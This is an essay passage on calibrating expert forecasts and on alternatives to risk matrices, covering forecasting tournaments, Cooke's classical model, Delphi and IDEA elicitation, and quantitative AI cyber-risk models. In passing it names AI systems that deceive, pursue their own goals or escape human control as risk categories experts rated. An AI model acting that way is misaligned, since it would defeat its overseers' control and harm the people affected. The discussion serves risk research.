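Hubbard's course doesn't teach an expert on AI risk how often safeguards fail or how a failure could spread. If it simply makes the expert less sure that no disaster will happen, the 3% estimate will go up, even if there is no reason to think the danger is greater.

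## Training in forecasting tournaments

The Good Judgment Project ran the best available test of whether training improves forecasts of real events. Its researchers randomly assigned volunteers to receive either up to an hour's instruction or none, then compared their forecasts of world events over the following months. The untrained volunteers served as a control group, which the study of Canadian analysts lacked.

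The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored the tournament. Five university-based teams competed at first. After two years the Good Judgment Project was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the other four, according to *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017).

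### How the trial worked

Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe the first two years of the tournament in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. In the first year, they randomly assigned 1,593 people to one of two kinds of training or to none. Some worked alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, and some worked in online teams. All had a university degree, and nearly two-thirds had some postgraduate education. Participants earned $150 regardless of their accuracy, and leaderboards displayed the best scores.

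Probability training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from a comparison class, a set of similar past cases, and ask how often the event had happened in it. One question in 2011 was whether there would be a deadly confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of December. The base rate for a four-month period was roughly 20%, so a forecaster could start there and adjust for the latest news. The training also advised people to average estimates from several sources, revise their forecasts as evidence came in, and watch for common errors such as overconfidence. Scenario training instead taught people to imagine several futures, question their assumptions and check that their probabilities added up.

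*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers all four years. The researchers merged the two kinds of training in the second year and added advice on political analysis in the third. Like Hubbard's course, the training included a quiz in which people stated their confidence and then saw how accurate they had been. But it also taught several ways to make better estimates, so the trial cannot show what effect the calibration exercise would have had alone.

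Questions stayed open for about three months on average, and forecasters could change their probabilities at any time before a question closed. The researchers scored each forecaster's current probability for each day and averaged the scores. They used the original version of the Brier score, which adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no" and so gives twice the usual figure on a yes-or-no question. On this scale Anna's 0.16 would be 0.32. People chose which questions to answer, so the researchers also compared each score with the average for the same question, so that picking easy ones gave no advantage.

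### The size of the gain

Trained forecasters did better in all four years. These are Chang and colleagues' results for people who worked alone, and rounding explains the small mismatches between the scores and the percentages:

| Year and training | Untrained people | Trained people | Brier score, untrained | Brier score, trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability | 152 | 119 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
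| 1, scenario | 152 | 113 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2, combined | 194 | 205 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3, combined | 116 | 97 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4, combined | 131 | 102 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

For ordinary political questions, a gain of this size is much larger than the gain from a finer scale. In Friedman and colleagues' study of the same tournament, rounding untrained individuals' forecasts to seven equal bands worsened their Brier scores by an average of only 0.5%. An organisation whose experts resemble these volunteers would benefit more from an hour of training than from debating whether its matrix needs five levels or seven.

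The exact percentages are less certain than they appear in the table. Returning forecasters stayed in the same group each year, so many trained forecasters in later years had probably taken more than one version of the training. Among newcomers, the gains in years two, three and four were 10%, 3% and 7%, and none was statistically significant by itself.

Chang and colleagues also left out anyone who answered 30 questions or fewer. This could have distorted the comparison, because trained people answered fewer questions in the first year. But Mellers and colleagues included nearly everyone and still found a clear benefit from training.

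### Calibration, resolution and noise

Mellers and colleagues found that training improved both calibration and resolution in each of the first two years, but they did not calculate how much of the gain came from each. The statistical evidence is much stronger for resolution. Chance alone would produce such a large difference in resolution less than once in 1,000 trials, compared with about once in 20 for calibration.

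The improvement in resolution matters because Hubbard's course seemed mainly to lower people's confidence. Lower confidence can improve calibration, but it does little for resolution, since people still consider the same events the most likely.

Moore and colleagues measured the change in confidence directly, using 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made in the first three years. They counted a forecast as right if the person had rated the actual outcome as the most likely.

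| Group | Average confidence | Forecasts that were right | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| In a team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| In a team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training at least halved overconfidence. About two-thirds of the reduction came from forecasters becoming less confident and one-third from their being right more often.

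General advice about probability can improve resolution by reducing noise, even though it gives forecasters no new facts about Syria or the bond market. Suppose that Emma knows enough to divide 200 events into 100 with a 70% chance and 100 with a 30% chance, but her mood randomly moves each forecast up or down by 20 percentage points. She gives 90% to 50 events, of which 35 happen, and 10% to another 50, of which 15 happen. She gives 50% to the other 100, although half of them have a 70% chance and half have a 30% chance. Her Brier score on the usual scale is 0.25, the same as if she had said 50% every time. Without the noise, she would score 0.21 with the same knowledge, and half of the improvement would come from calibration and half from resolution.

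Satopää and colleagues found that training improved forecasts mainly by reducing noise. They estimated that it improved individuals' Brier scores by 7.0% for forecasts 30 days before the outcome. Less noise accounted for 6.2 percentage points of this (nearly 90% of the gain), less bias for 0.8, and more information for none. For people in teams, less noise accounted for just over 80% of the gain.

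This was a surprise, because the researchers had designed the training to correct biases. The main bias in the data was expecting too much change. Only about 19% of the questions ended in a change from the status quo, and individuals with training overestimated the chance of one by almost as much as those without it. Satopää and colleagues suggest that correcting this bias takes more work, because the forecaster has to choose a suitable comparison class and collect data on it. They suspect that training reduced noise by helping people turn vague hunches into numbers more consistently. Someone who understands that 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and 90% only 9 to 1, is less likely to use the two figures interchangeably.

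The model counts overconfidence as noise, so much of the fall in noise could mean only that people became more cautious. The separate evidence on resolution makes it unlikely that caution explains the entire fall.

Karimi Motahhar and Gruca (*How does training reduce miscalibration?*, 2021) used a different method to reanalyse the initial forecasts that 307 people made in the first year. Forecasts made without training were too extreme and too high overall. Training appeared to make forecasts less extreme, but the estimate was so imprecise that the true effect could have been close to zero. They found no clear effect of training on the tendency to forecast too high, which agrees with Satopää and colleagues' result for bias.

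### Practice and experience

Moore and colleagues found no sign that the benefit of training faded over the forecasting year, which lasted about nine months, though they had expected it to. It may have helped that forecasters could reopen the training material at any time and that everyone received regular feedback on their Brier scores. The trial did not include a group that had training without feedback, so the result may not hold for a company that trains its staff but never scores their forecasts.

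People who had taken part for three years were no better calibrated than people in their first year. In the second year of Chang and colleagues' data, untrained veterans and untrained newcomers both had an average Brier score of 0.39. Weather forecasters do seem to learn from feedback, probably because they predict rain over and over, whereas these volunteers answered a few dozen questions that had little in common.

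Chang and colleagues also measured practice within a question by counting how many forecasts each person made on it. Trained people made more forecasts per question, averaging 1.58 against 1.35 for untrained people in the first year and 4.27 against 1.90 in the third. This extra revision accounted for roughly a sixth of the benefit of training in the first year. It contributed similarly in the third year but not reliably in the second or fourth. The number of forecasts doesn't measure practice alone, because later forecasts can also use newer information. When Mellers and colleagues allowed for when and how often people forecast, training still improved accuracy.

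In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which pieces of advice they had used. Forecasts explained with a comparison class had an average Brier score of 0.17, while those with no box ticked averaged 0.37. Using the advice on political analysis had no clear link with accuracy. These figures do not prove that comparison classes caused the better scores, because forecasters chose when to use them, and questions with an obvious history may be easier. If they did, the most useful part of the training would be the hardest to apply to an AI catastrophe, because there are no past cases to count.

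### Teams, selection and averaging

Of the changes that improved accuracy in the tournament, training took the fewest resources but did not have the largest effect. The table gives Satopää and colleagues' estimates of how much each change improved the Brier score 30 days before the outcome, with the contribution of each source of error in percentage points.

| Change | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Total improvement |
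|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training people who work alone | 0.8 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 7.0% |
| Training people in teams | 0.9 | 1.3 | 10.0 | 12.2% |
| Putting untrained people in teams | 3.7 | 2.0 | 8.3 | 14.0% |
| Putting trained people in teams | 6.0 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 17.9% |
| From trained teams to superforecaster teams | 10.0 | 6.4 | 16.9 | 33.3% |

Teams reduced noise and bias and added information. Members shared news articles and challenged one another's reasons, and the researchers taught them to do this constructively, so the team effect includes some extra training. Laboratory studies had suggested that discussion mostly makes people more confident. In Moore and colleagues' data, untrained team members were 0.9 points more confident than people who worked alone, but they were right 2.2 points more often. Moore and colleagues think it helped that the members were strangers with no reason to get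 along or impress each other, and that their only shared task was to be accurate. Colleagues who meet to fill in a risk matrix work under very different conditions.

The superforecasters' lead is the largest in the table and the hardest to interpret, because the researchers did not assign people to that group at random. After the first year they put the 60 best performers, five from each experimental group, in five elite teams. These forecasters' scores did not fall back towards the average, as they should have if luck had produced the first-year results. But skill explains only part of their lead, because they also had excellent teammates and worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question while members of ordinary teams made 1.6. An organisation could copy the method by scoring its experts on ordinary questions and giving more weight to those who do well, but it would need at least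 a year of forecasts to identify them.

Combining many people's forecasts also helps. Satopää and colleagues found that simple averaging reduces noise, while prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduce bias and extract more information. According to Mellers and colleagues, the project's best formula weighted some forecasters more than others, discounted old forecasts and then pushed the combined probability towards 0% or 100%. The last step makes sense when people have different evidence. If five forecasters each say 70% for a different reason, their combined evidence supports a figure above 70%.

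Training and averaging both improve forecasts mainly by removing noise. Training should therefore add less when an organisation already averages many people's forecasts, and help most when a decision depends on one expert's estimate.

### Transfer to other subjects

The general-knowledge quizzes in most calibration courses test how well people judge what they already know. Nobody knew the answers to the tournament questions when they opened, and forecasters could do research, follow the news and change their minds. Better tournament scores are therefore much stronger evidence than better quiz scores that training would be useful at work.

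The subjects also varied widely, from the Syrian civil war to Ebola, bond yields and Arctic sea ice, and the same general advice helped on average. But the benefit may have differed greatly between subjects, so the result does not guarantee a benefit in any particular field.

*Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* adds a small test from football, using general training that needed no instructor. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice estimated the training's effect by sorting people into groups with similar characteristics and comparing trained and untrained people within each group. This method, called matching, can correct only for differences that the researchers measured. If the students who did the harder training were also more motivated, for example, their better forecasts could partly reflect that. The researchers call their modest result a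 proof of concept.

In a larger study, *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, Martin and Mandel (2025) tested training based on performance feedback in two experiments with 610 and 871 people. The training did not improve their calibration. This shows that short training can fail, and the tournament's success may be due in good part to what it taught besides calibration.

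*Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns against assuming that forecasting skill carries over easily between fields, and notes that several studies have found a benefit from knowing the subject. The tournament only weakly supports this view. Moore and colleagues asked the volunteer forecasters to rate their own expertise on each question, and those who rated themselves highly were barely more accurate or better calibrated than the rest. But self-ratings are a poor substitute for a test of knowledge. In Stone and Opel's experiment, a lecture on art history improved forecasts about art.

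### Longer horizons and unlikely events

Training seems to improve forecasts of events up to a few months away, not only imminent ones. Mellers and colleagues compared forecasts from the first week of a question, the middle two weeks and the last week. Training helped in all three periods in the first year, but in the second year the benefit was reliable only in the middle two weeks. Satopää and colleagues found that training reduced noise in teams' forecasts more 30 to 60 days before the outcome than in the final month.

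No question in Moore and colleagues' data stayed open for longer than 549 days, so the trial did not test forecasts five or ten years ahead. Tetlock's earlier study of political experts suggests that overconfidence may be greater on longer-term questions. Moore and colleagues report that his experts were overconfident by more than 20 percentage points on long-term questions in their own fields, but by only about 3 on short-term questions outside them. These questions also differed in subject, so the longer horizon may not explain the whole gap.

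The question about a deadly confrontation in the South and East China Seas shows another limit. The best forecasters started at about 20% and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without one. On 11 December 2011, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams had an average Brier score of 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Steady forecasts of about 15% and 19%, respectively, would have produced those scores. The lower forecast may still have been reasonable, because events with a 15% chance sometimes happen. It would take many such questions to find out whether training improves people's judgement of unlikely events.

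IARPA wanted tournament questions with uncertain answers, and it considered a question too easy if the event had less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance of happening. By that standard, it would have rejected a question about an AI disaster with a 3% chance.

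## Structured elicitation and quantitative models in place of a matrix

An organisation still has to combine even a good expert probability with an estimate of the harm and with the estimates for its other risks. Hubbard and Seiersen propose doing this with a Monte Carlo simulation instead of a matrix. For each risk, an expert gives the probability that it occurs in the coming year and a 90% range for the loss. The simulation turns these into a loss exceedance curve, which shows the chance of losing more than any given amount.

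### Two risks on one curve

Suppose an expert estimates that a company has a 40% chance of a serious computer outage next year, costing between $100,000 and $1 million, and a 4% chance of a theft of customer data, costing between $1 million and $20 million. Hubbard and Seiersen usually assume that losses follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. Losses then can't be negative, and a few are much larger than the rest. Each of the expert's ranges determines a distribution, because 5% of losses must fall below the range and 5% above it.

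For each simulated year, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each risk. If the outage's number is below 0.4, the outage happens and the computer draws its cost from the distribution. It does the same for the theft, using 0.04, and adds up the losses. The share of simulated years with a total above $1 million is the height of the curve at $1 million. If the two risks are independent, the chances are:

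| Loss in one year above | Outage | Data theft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 38% | 4.0% | 40% |
| $500,000 | 10% | 4.0% | 14% |
| $1 million | 2.0% | 3.8% | 5.8% |
| $5 million | Below 0.01% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| $20 million | Below 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

On the British scale, the outage would score 5 for likelihood and the theft 3. But the theft accounts for nearly all the losses above $5 million on the curve, and its average cost is higher, at about $270,000 a year against $160,000 for the outage. A defence that halves the chance of theft would save about $135,000 a year and cut the chance of losing more than $5 million from 1.9% to 0.9%. The board can also decide in advance how much risk it will accept at each level of loss, and check whether the curve stays below that limit.

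These results depend on the expert's ranges. Before their course, fewer than half of the Canadian analysts' "90%" ranges contained the right answer. If the range for the theft has only a 50% chance of containing the loss, with the rest split evenly above and below, the chance of losing more than $20 million to theft is 1%, not 0.2%. Under the same assumption, the simulation understates the chance of losses above $100 million by a factor of about 250.

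### Cooke's classical model

Besides training, another response to overconfident ranges is to test the experts and rely more on those who do well. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known way of doing this, the classical model, and analysts have used it for volcanic hazards, food-borne disease and the effect of melting ice sheets on sea level. Calleo (2026) sets out the calculation in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*.

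The analyst first asks the experts test questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives three figures that, by the expert's estimate, the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These figures divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. Over 20 questions, a perfect result is 1, 9, 9 and 1 true values in the respective bins.

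The calibration score measures how far the actual result departs from this. If *N* is the number of questions, *s* the share of true values that landed in a bin and *p* the share that should have, the analyst calculates:

*T* = 2*N* × the sum over the four bins of *s* × ln(*s* / *p*)

*T* is zero for a perfect match. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by chance.

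Narrower ranges earn a higher information score. For each question, the analyst takes the span that covers every expert's figures and the true value, and widens it by 10% at each end. If *r* is the share of this span that a bin takes up, the information score is the sum of *p* × ln(*p* / *r*) over the four bins, averaged over the questions. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and scales the weights so that they add up to 100%.

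Suppose Farid's ranges cover 60% of the span on every question and Grace's cover 20%, centred on the same middle figure:

| | Farid | Grace |
|---|---|---|
| True values in the four bins | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 4, 6, 6, 4 |
| *T* | 1.8 | 12.4 |
| Calibration score | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| Product of the scores | 0.14 | 0.007 |
| Weight | 95% | 5% |

Grace's answers are five times as informative, but Farid's calibration score is about 100 times as high, so he gets nearly all the weight. The analyst may also exclude experts whose calibration scores fall below a cutoff, choosing the cutoff that makes the combined forecast score best on the test questions. The final forecast is the weighted average of the remaining experts' distributions.

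Such testing seems necessary. Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* reports that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 applications of the model from 2006 to 2015 were statistically accurate.

Hubbard's training course made the Canadian analysts less confident on both types of question, although they were overconfident on only one. Weighting can avoid this problem because a test shows which way each expert errs, and the analyst can act on the result without changing how anyone thinks. Weighting can also improve resolution by giving more influence to the experts who know more, but it cannot help if nobody on the panel knows enough. The model scores ranges for quantities, so it suits an estimate of the damage from an AI disaster better than the 3% probability that the disaster happens.

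### Performance weights against equal weights

The obvious alternative to performance weights is to give every expert the same weight. Cooke and Louis Goossens compared the two approaches in 45 studies, and performance weights scored higher in 44. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) identifies two problems with this comparison. It judged the forecasts with the same formula and the same questions that set the weights.

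A fairer test sets the weights with some of the questions and scores the forecasts on the others. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Abigail Colson and Cooke ran this test on the 33 later studies. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 studies when the same questions were used for both steps, and in 26 when 80% of the questions were used to set the weights and the other 20% to score the forecasts.

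That is still a clear majority, but performance weighting scored higher because its ranges were narrower. On the held-out questions, its forecasts were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but less well calibrated. Cooke's formula multiplies calibration by informativeness, so a large gain in one can outweigh a loss in the other. An organisation worried about catastrophe might reasonably prefer the wider, better-calibrated ranges of equal weighting.

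Critics, including Robert Clemen, also object that the calibration score is not a "proper" scoring rule, so experts may be able to improve their score by misreporting what they believe. They add that the weights depend heavily on which questions the analyst picks. Many studies use ten or twenty questions, but *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

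Calleo identifies a problem that earlier critics had largely missed. The calibration score assumes that the test questions are independent, but analysts often ask about the same indicator in several countries or years. If an oil shock pushes inflation above everyone's range in ten countries at once, a well-calibrated expert appears to have made ten separate mistakes. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should reject 5% of calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three real social-science studies, Calleo's main estimates imply that the 18 to 21 test questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

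Evidence from epidemic forecasting is mixed as well. *Chimeric forecasting* (2022) compared equal weights with a form of performance weighting in forecasts of US deaths from COVID-19. Performance weights improved the combined forecast from computer models and worsened the one from human forecasters. The pattern reversed when the researchers filled in missing forecasts by a different method.

Equal weights therefore seem a sensible default unless an organisation has many varied, relevant test questions. Test questions are worth asking even with equal weights, because the answers show whether the average is overconfident. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the method "fairly demanding", and the work of preparing good questions may determine which method many organisations choose.

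### The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol

Experts can also learn from one another and improve their estimates before the estimates are combined. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer separately and a facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons. The experts then revise their estimates, often over several rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or talkative member to dominate, as can happen when colleagues fill in a matrix together.

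In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi. Delphi was more accurate than averaging separate estimates in 12 of 16 comparisons and less accurate in two. It beat ordinary group discussion in five of eight and lost in one. These counts favour Delphi but do not show how much more accurate it was.

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a modified Delphi method. Experts first research the question and answer it alone. They then see one another's answers, discuss them with a facilitator, and make a second private estimate. The analyst combines the results mathematically. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and the experts do not have to agree. For each quantity, they give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits.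 Choosing their own confidence level is supposed to reduce overconfidence.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which IDEA discussions made answers more accurate. The paper's own small pilot shows both the value and the danger of discussion. The researchers told cybersecurity experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of successfully creating malware without AI. They asked the experts to estimate the group's chance with help from an AI model, given the hardest task the model could solve on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges.

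For the easiest task, one expert began at 75% and moved to 30% after the discussion, close to everyone else. For the hardest, which had taken the fastest human team five and a half hours, the five experts who answered were in two separate groups:

| Group | First estimates | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| A | 65%, 70%, 75% | 70%, 70%, 75% |
| B | 37%, 38% | 38%, 38% |

Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model this capable would help them a great deal. Group B thought that real malware development was much messier than a self-contained puzzle. Either group alone would have given the impression of near-consensus. Discussion can reduce noise within a group without correcting an error its members share, so an organisation should run at least two groups and compare them.

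### A quantitative model of AI risk

SaferAI, the research organisation behind the pilot, later built a full alternative to the risk matrix for AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

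The modellers begin by choosing scenarios, such as a criminal group holding a small company's data to ransom. They express the yearly harm from each scenario as a product:

expected harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They then divide the chance of success into the steps of the attack, such as gaining access and spreading through the network. They use historical data and expert review to set a baseline for each factor without AI. To test the review, the researchers altered three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one expert, who objected to all three.

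Next, experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular benchmark task. The ransomware scenario has ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to supply 50 best guesses with ranges and reasons. Murray, Quarks and colleagues approached 43 specialists, and nine took part in a two-round IDEA study of this scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used an AI model that answered in the roles of five security experts.

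A Bayesian network links the estimates in a diagram where the probability of each quantity depends on the quantities that feed into it. The benchmark result feeds into the attack steps, and each step's chance of success is conditional on the previous step succeeding. The computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Repeating this thousands of times produces a distribution of expected yearly damage. Every expert is equally likely to be picked, so the method uses equal weights rather than Cooke's.

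The results implied that the best AI models of late 2025 had raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The experts in the ransomware study disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Murray, Quarks and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group's average. The correlation was 0.38 on average but varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts were about as certain when their guess was far from the average as when it was close. The AI estimator's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Overall, the human experts predicted a far larger increase in risk than the AI estimator did, in some cases more than ten times larger.

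The resulting distribution shows uncertainty about the *average* yearly harm, whereas Hubbard and Seiersen's curve shows how much harm a single year might bring. If everyone knows that an attack has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, the average is exactly $100 million. The distribution would then be a single spike at $100 million and wouldn't show the possible $10 billion loss. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably understates risks with rare, extreme losses, and recommend modelling those separately.

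### Multiplying guesses

Dividing a risk into steps makes each step easier to estimate, but small errors in the same direction build up quickly. If an attack has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds 35% of the time. An expert who estimates 80% for each step will get 11% for the whole attack.

Connections between the steps can matter even more. Suppose an attack has five steps, and attackers succeed at each one half the time on average. Multiplying gives a 3% chance of completing all five. But if half the attackers are skilled and succeed at every step 90% of the time, while the rest succeed 10% of the time, the true chance is 30%. Asking experts for the chance of each step *given* success so far solves this only if they raise their later estimates enough. The SaferAI method also leaves out some connections, such as the likelihood that more criminals will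 attempt an attack once it becomes easier.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed these difficulties. A model with five factors has ten pairs that might be connected, and one with ten factors has 45. Most current models assume no connections, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping that malware avoid detection. Participants doubted that more detailed models were worthwhile when the data were so poor, and warned that detail could create a false sense of accuracy. Many models may also give only a lower bound on the total risk, because they cover just a few of the possible routes to harm.

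SaferAI's results show how a precise output can have a weak basis. In two scenarios, including espionage by the most capable states, AI appeared to *reduce* the expected damage. This was partly because the AI estimator predicted that existing tools would hinder skilled attackers. Its ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowered the average even where it predicted little change. A reader who saw only the final figure could mistake this effect for a finding about espionage. Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

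A matrix would depend on the same guesses as a quantitative model, but the model at least records them, so a critic can change one and see how much the result changes. If a plausible change in one estimate multiplies the total by ten, the organisation should report that sensitivity instead of a single figure.

Experts are harder to test on AI than on volcanoes or food poisoning. An organisation could ask them about next year's ransomware attacks or benchmark scores, but someone who predicts those well may know little about how an AI system could escape human control. The answers may also all depend on how fast AI improves, which would make them correlated. Calleo's formula implies that if the underlying correlation between every pair of questions is at least 0.25, no number of test questions can provide more information than about 15 independent ones.

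Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a model when the whole model can't be tested. For example, researchers can run a trial in which novices attempt one step of an attack with and without AI, then compare the result with the experts' estimate for that step. Workshop participants also favoured building several models on different assumptions. Two models might produce very different estimates of the total damage but the same answer about which safeguard would prevent the most, which may be enough for an organisation deciding what to fund.

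## Severity scales and likelihood bands in current AI risk assessments

Recent assessments of AI risk combine parts of the risk matrix with parts of the methods that Hubbard and Seiersen propose to replace it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts from 37 countries estimated how much harm each of 24 kinds of AI risk would do in the five years to September 2030. The risks ranged from fraud and toxic content to AI-enabled weapons and AI systems that pursue their own goals.

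### A severity scale that keeps the probabilities

To qualify, experts needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. In September 2025, they spread 100 percentage points over five severity levels for each risk. They could revise their estimates in two more rounds, in October and November. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

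The severity scale covers ten areas of harm, including privacy, democratic norms and damage to the environment. These are the levels for two of them:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2, minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
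| 4, severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

This is a severity scale, not a full risk matrix, because it has no likelihood bands or coloured cells. The experts' percentages are kept in the results. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a single level per risk because that would have hidden the experts' uncertainty.

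Each expert answered for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and companies take no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. With business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. These are the five with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% confidence interval) | Chance with mitigations |
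|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

"Competitive dynamics" means a race in which companies or states release unsafe systems. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, which could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's own goals. This category overlaps with the weapons category, which covers only deliberate human use. With mitigations, environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10%, and no risk fell below 5%.

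### What the average severity hides

Averaging the five levels treats the steps between them as equal. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from level 1 to level 2 raises the average by 0.1, and so does moving them from level 4 to level 5. But the first move adds at most $100,000 to the expected loss, while the second adds at least $9 billion.

Experts with very different beliefs about catastrophe can therefore produce the same average of 3.49. An expert could reach it by dividing all the points between levels 3 and 4, which gives catastrophe no chance, or between levels 1 and 5, which gives it a 62% chance.

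The experts' answers were much closer together than that, but the averages still lose information. Three risks have the same average, 3.49, but their chances of catastrophe range from 16.6% to 21.5%, although the confidence intervals overlap so much that this gap could be due to chance. The average for false information is only 1% lower than for dangerous capabilities, yet its chance of catastrophe is 40% lower.

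The risks also rank differently by average severity than by chance of catastrophe. AI misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against human goals or values, is not in the top five by average severity, but its estimated chance of catastrophe under business as usual is about 17%, compared with 12.8% for false information. A reader who saw only the averages would rank false information above misalignment, but an organisation that mainly wants to prevent catastrophes should probably do the opposite.

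A risk matrix would have lost more information. With mitigations, all 24 chances of catastrophe in the Delphi study lie between 5% and about 12%. The British likelihood scale has a single band from 5% to 25%, so a matrix using it would put all 24 in the same cell, even though some are more than twice as likely as others. The Delphi study kept the percentages, so readers can still see these differences.

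Range compression is severe within the top level, and keeping the percentages does not reduce it. A disaster that kills 1.1 million people and one that kills everybody both count as level 5. The experts did not say how they would divide their points between the two, or which kind of harm they had in mind. Saeri and colleagues point out that one example of a level 5 harm, a permanent authoritarian regime, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

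The dollar scale also has a gap. Saeri and colleagues ran a pilot in which six experts talked through their answers, and learned that $10 billion was too low a threshold for catastrophe because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. They raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the top of level 4 at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level. They decided against a sixth level because it would have made a long survey harder.

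It also matters whether experts add up losses over time. One expert on discrimination thought it would be hard to keep the damage below $20 billion a year with pragmatic measures. One year's damage at that rate falls in the gap between levels 4 and 5, but five years' damage comes to $100 billion, which counts as catastrophic.

Saeri and colleagues contrast their figures with much lower ones from forecasting tournaments, which ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030 but used a threshold of about 800 million deaths. The higher threshold could explain the whole gap. If a disaster that kills ten times as many people is one-tenth as likely, a 21.5% chance of more than a million deaths implies about a 0.03% chance of more than 800 million. But the 21.5% also includes financial losses and other harms that might kill nobody, so we cannot tell from the study whether its experts agree with the tournament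 forecasters.

They also say their results are within an order of magnitude of estimates from forecasting platforms. As an example, they cite a Metaculus question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. Their own estimate is about a million deaths, a threshold 1,000 times higher, so agreement with the Metaculus forecast is weak support for it.

### From "10%" to "intolerable"

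Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as averages of the panel's beliefs, not calibrated frequencies. The panelists were specialists without a forecasting record, and earlier research found that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than other experts. Each panelist rated only risks in their own field, which may be the ones that worry them most.

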